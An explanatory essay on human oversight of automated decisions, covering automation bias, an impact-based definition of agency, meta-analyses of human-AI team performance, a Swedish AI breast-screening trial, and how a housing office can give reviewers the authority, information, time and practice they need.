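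A more reliable machine can make the person checking it less reliable. Suppose a clerk checks 100 computer-generated letters a day, 200 days a year. If 2 percent of the letters are faulty, she sees 400 faulty letters a year. If the program improves until only one letter in ten thousand is faulty, she sees two. She will probably stop expecting mistakes, and may not recognise one when it comes. Pilots and drivers face a similar problem. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, notes that operators disengage when a system is usually right, and are then least able to react when it fails.

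Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output even when their own senses or other information contradict it. A clerk with this bias might see a payslip for 1,400 euros but still approve the program's summary, which lists 1,900. People who leave a task to a machine for long enough may also lose the skill to do it themselves, and then cannot check the machine's work properly.

In 2024 Soltanzadeh concluded more broadly from such findings that human oversight cannot draw on people's strengths without also bringing in their weaknesses. Proposals for oversight usually assign people a role because they can reason, understand context and judge values, but the same operator can also get tired, form biases and lose concentration. Any of these traits may determine what the operator does in practice. A better machine would not solve this, because the problem lies in how the person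 and the machine interact.

The argument is sound as a warning against assuming that a capable person will make a system safe, but weaker as a case against relying on people's capacities at all. An office cannot separate a clerk's judgement from her fatigue, but it can influence which affects her work more by deciding whether she checks letters for one hour or eight.

### Agency as impact

Soltanzadeh proposes defining agency by impact instead of inner capacities. On this account, an agent is anything that makes a difference in the activities of the people who call it an agent. An ultrasound machine is an agent when a doctor bases a diagnosis on its images, but not when a second doctor ignores the same images. Similarly, a person whose advice everyone ignores has little agency, however wise the advice is.

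Soltanzadeh lists six channels through which people and machines can have an impact. In the housing office, they might look like this:

- **Goal setting:** the council decides whom public housing is for.
- **Sensation:** a scanner reads the application forms.
- **Evaluation:** the program turns the forms into points.
- **Action:** the office sends an offer or hands over the keys.
- **Design:** the supplier decides what clerks can see and change.
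- **Regulation:** legislators and managers set the rules for using the program.

People have traditionally regarded goal setting as the most powerful way to exert influence. Soltanzadeh argues that AI can change this. If an official formally makes every decision but always follows the program's evaluation, the program has more agency than she does. People may then have more influence through design and regulation than by taking part in individual decisions.

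This way of describing agency is useful because it lets a designer ask what would have happened without a person, instead of whether she was present. But a person can have an impact without improving the results. An official who overturned every tenth decision at random would have a large and harmful impact. A good overseer may also have little impact if the program rarely makes mistakes, so a low number of interventions does not prove that she is useless. Calling a program an agent also does not make it answerable for anything, and Soltanzadeh leaves open how agency relates to responsibility.

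### Experiments with people and AI

Finding out whether people improve a system's results requires experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

In the analysis that Li and colleagues cite, people with AI did on average 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The loss was 0.27 for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. For tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was a gain of 0.19, though this could have been due to chance.

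The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
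| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. A person replaces a wrong answer with a right one with probability *v*, and a right answer with a wrong one with probability *u*. Their combined accuracy is

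*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*,

which is higher than *a* only if

*v*/*u* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

To avoid lowering the accuracy of an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, a person has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The people identifying birds evidently managed this, and those reading hotel reviews did not. For a program that is right 98 percent of the time, the ratio has to be at least 49. A clerk who corrects 60 percent of that program's mistakes but spoils 2 percent of its correct answers lowers its accuracy from 98 to about 97.2 percent. Her review may still be worthwhile if the mistakes she corrects do much more harm than the ones she adds.

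These experiments are now several years old. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work beforehand, giving some parts of the task to the AI and others to people. Those three showed an average gain, but they were too few to rule out chance.

The participants also had little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical study had a single session with 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers as they went along.

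Feedback on outcomes seems to matter most when the AI explains its output. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range included no gain. This may be because explanations can make wrong answers sound convincing, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. The evidence is tentative because no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

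Studying trained professionals doing their normal work is a better test. In a Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

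Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI reduced reading work by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Much of the rise in the detection rate therefore reflects additional cancers found at screening, and it is not yet clear how many of those would have become dangerous.

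The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It tested the more practical question of whether a new division of labour works better than the old one. Besides giving advice, the software directed the radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to need it. Vaccaro and colleagues had found similar arrangements in only three experiments.

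### Authority, information, time and practice

Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the overseer must understand the system, be able to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. The housing office can build these conditions into the job of the clerk who checks the program's decisions.

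The person reviewing the program's proposals needs real authority over the decision. If she has to write a page of reasons to reject a proposal but can accept it with one click, she will probably accept too many. The office could require the same short explanation for either choice, in at least a sample of cases, and make sure nobody penalises her for slowing down the queue. She also needs a way to correct the decision herself or pass it to someone who can.

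The reviewer's information should be partly independent of the program's. For some cases, she could read the original documents and record her own decision before seeing the program's. This takes longer than checking a finished proposal, but it prevents the program's answer from influencing hers. If the two decisions differ, the office knows that at least one is wrong. This method will still not catch a forged payslip that deceives both her and the program.

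A reviewer needs enough time to check each letter properly. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do at most ten an hour, so an office that gives her 60 letters an hour ensures that most of them won't be properly checked. It would do better to give her ten. Perhaps eight could be the letters that matter most, such as rejections and cases unlike any in the program's tests, and two could be picked at random to help the office discover mistakes it did not expect.

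To practice finding mistakes, she needs more of them than a good program makes. The office can add letters with known faults to her queue and remove them before they go out. It should tell her each time whether she was right, which participants in most of the older experiments did not learn. She could also handle some applications without the program to keep up the skills she needs to judge its work.

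The office can also plant mistakes in letters to measure how much the reviewer contributes. If she catches all of 59 planted mistakes, the office can be 95 percent confident that she catches at least 95 percent of similar mistakes, though real ones may be harder to spot. It should also count how often she makes a correct letter wrong. If she still misses most mistakes when she has enough time and evidence, the office should stop relying on her check and give her work where she can contribute more, such as hearing appeals.
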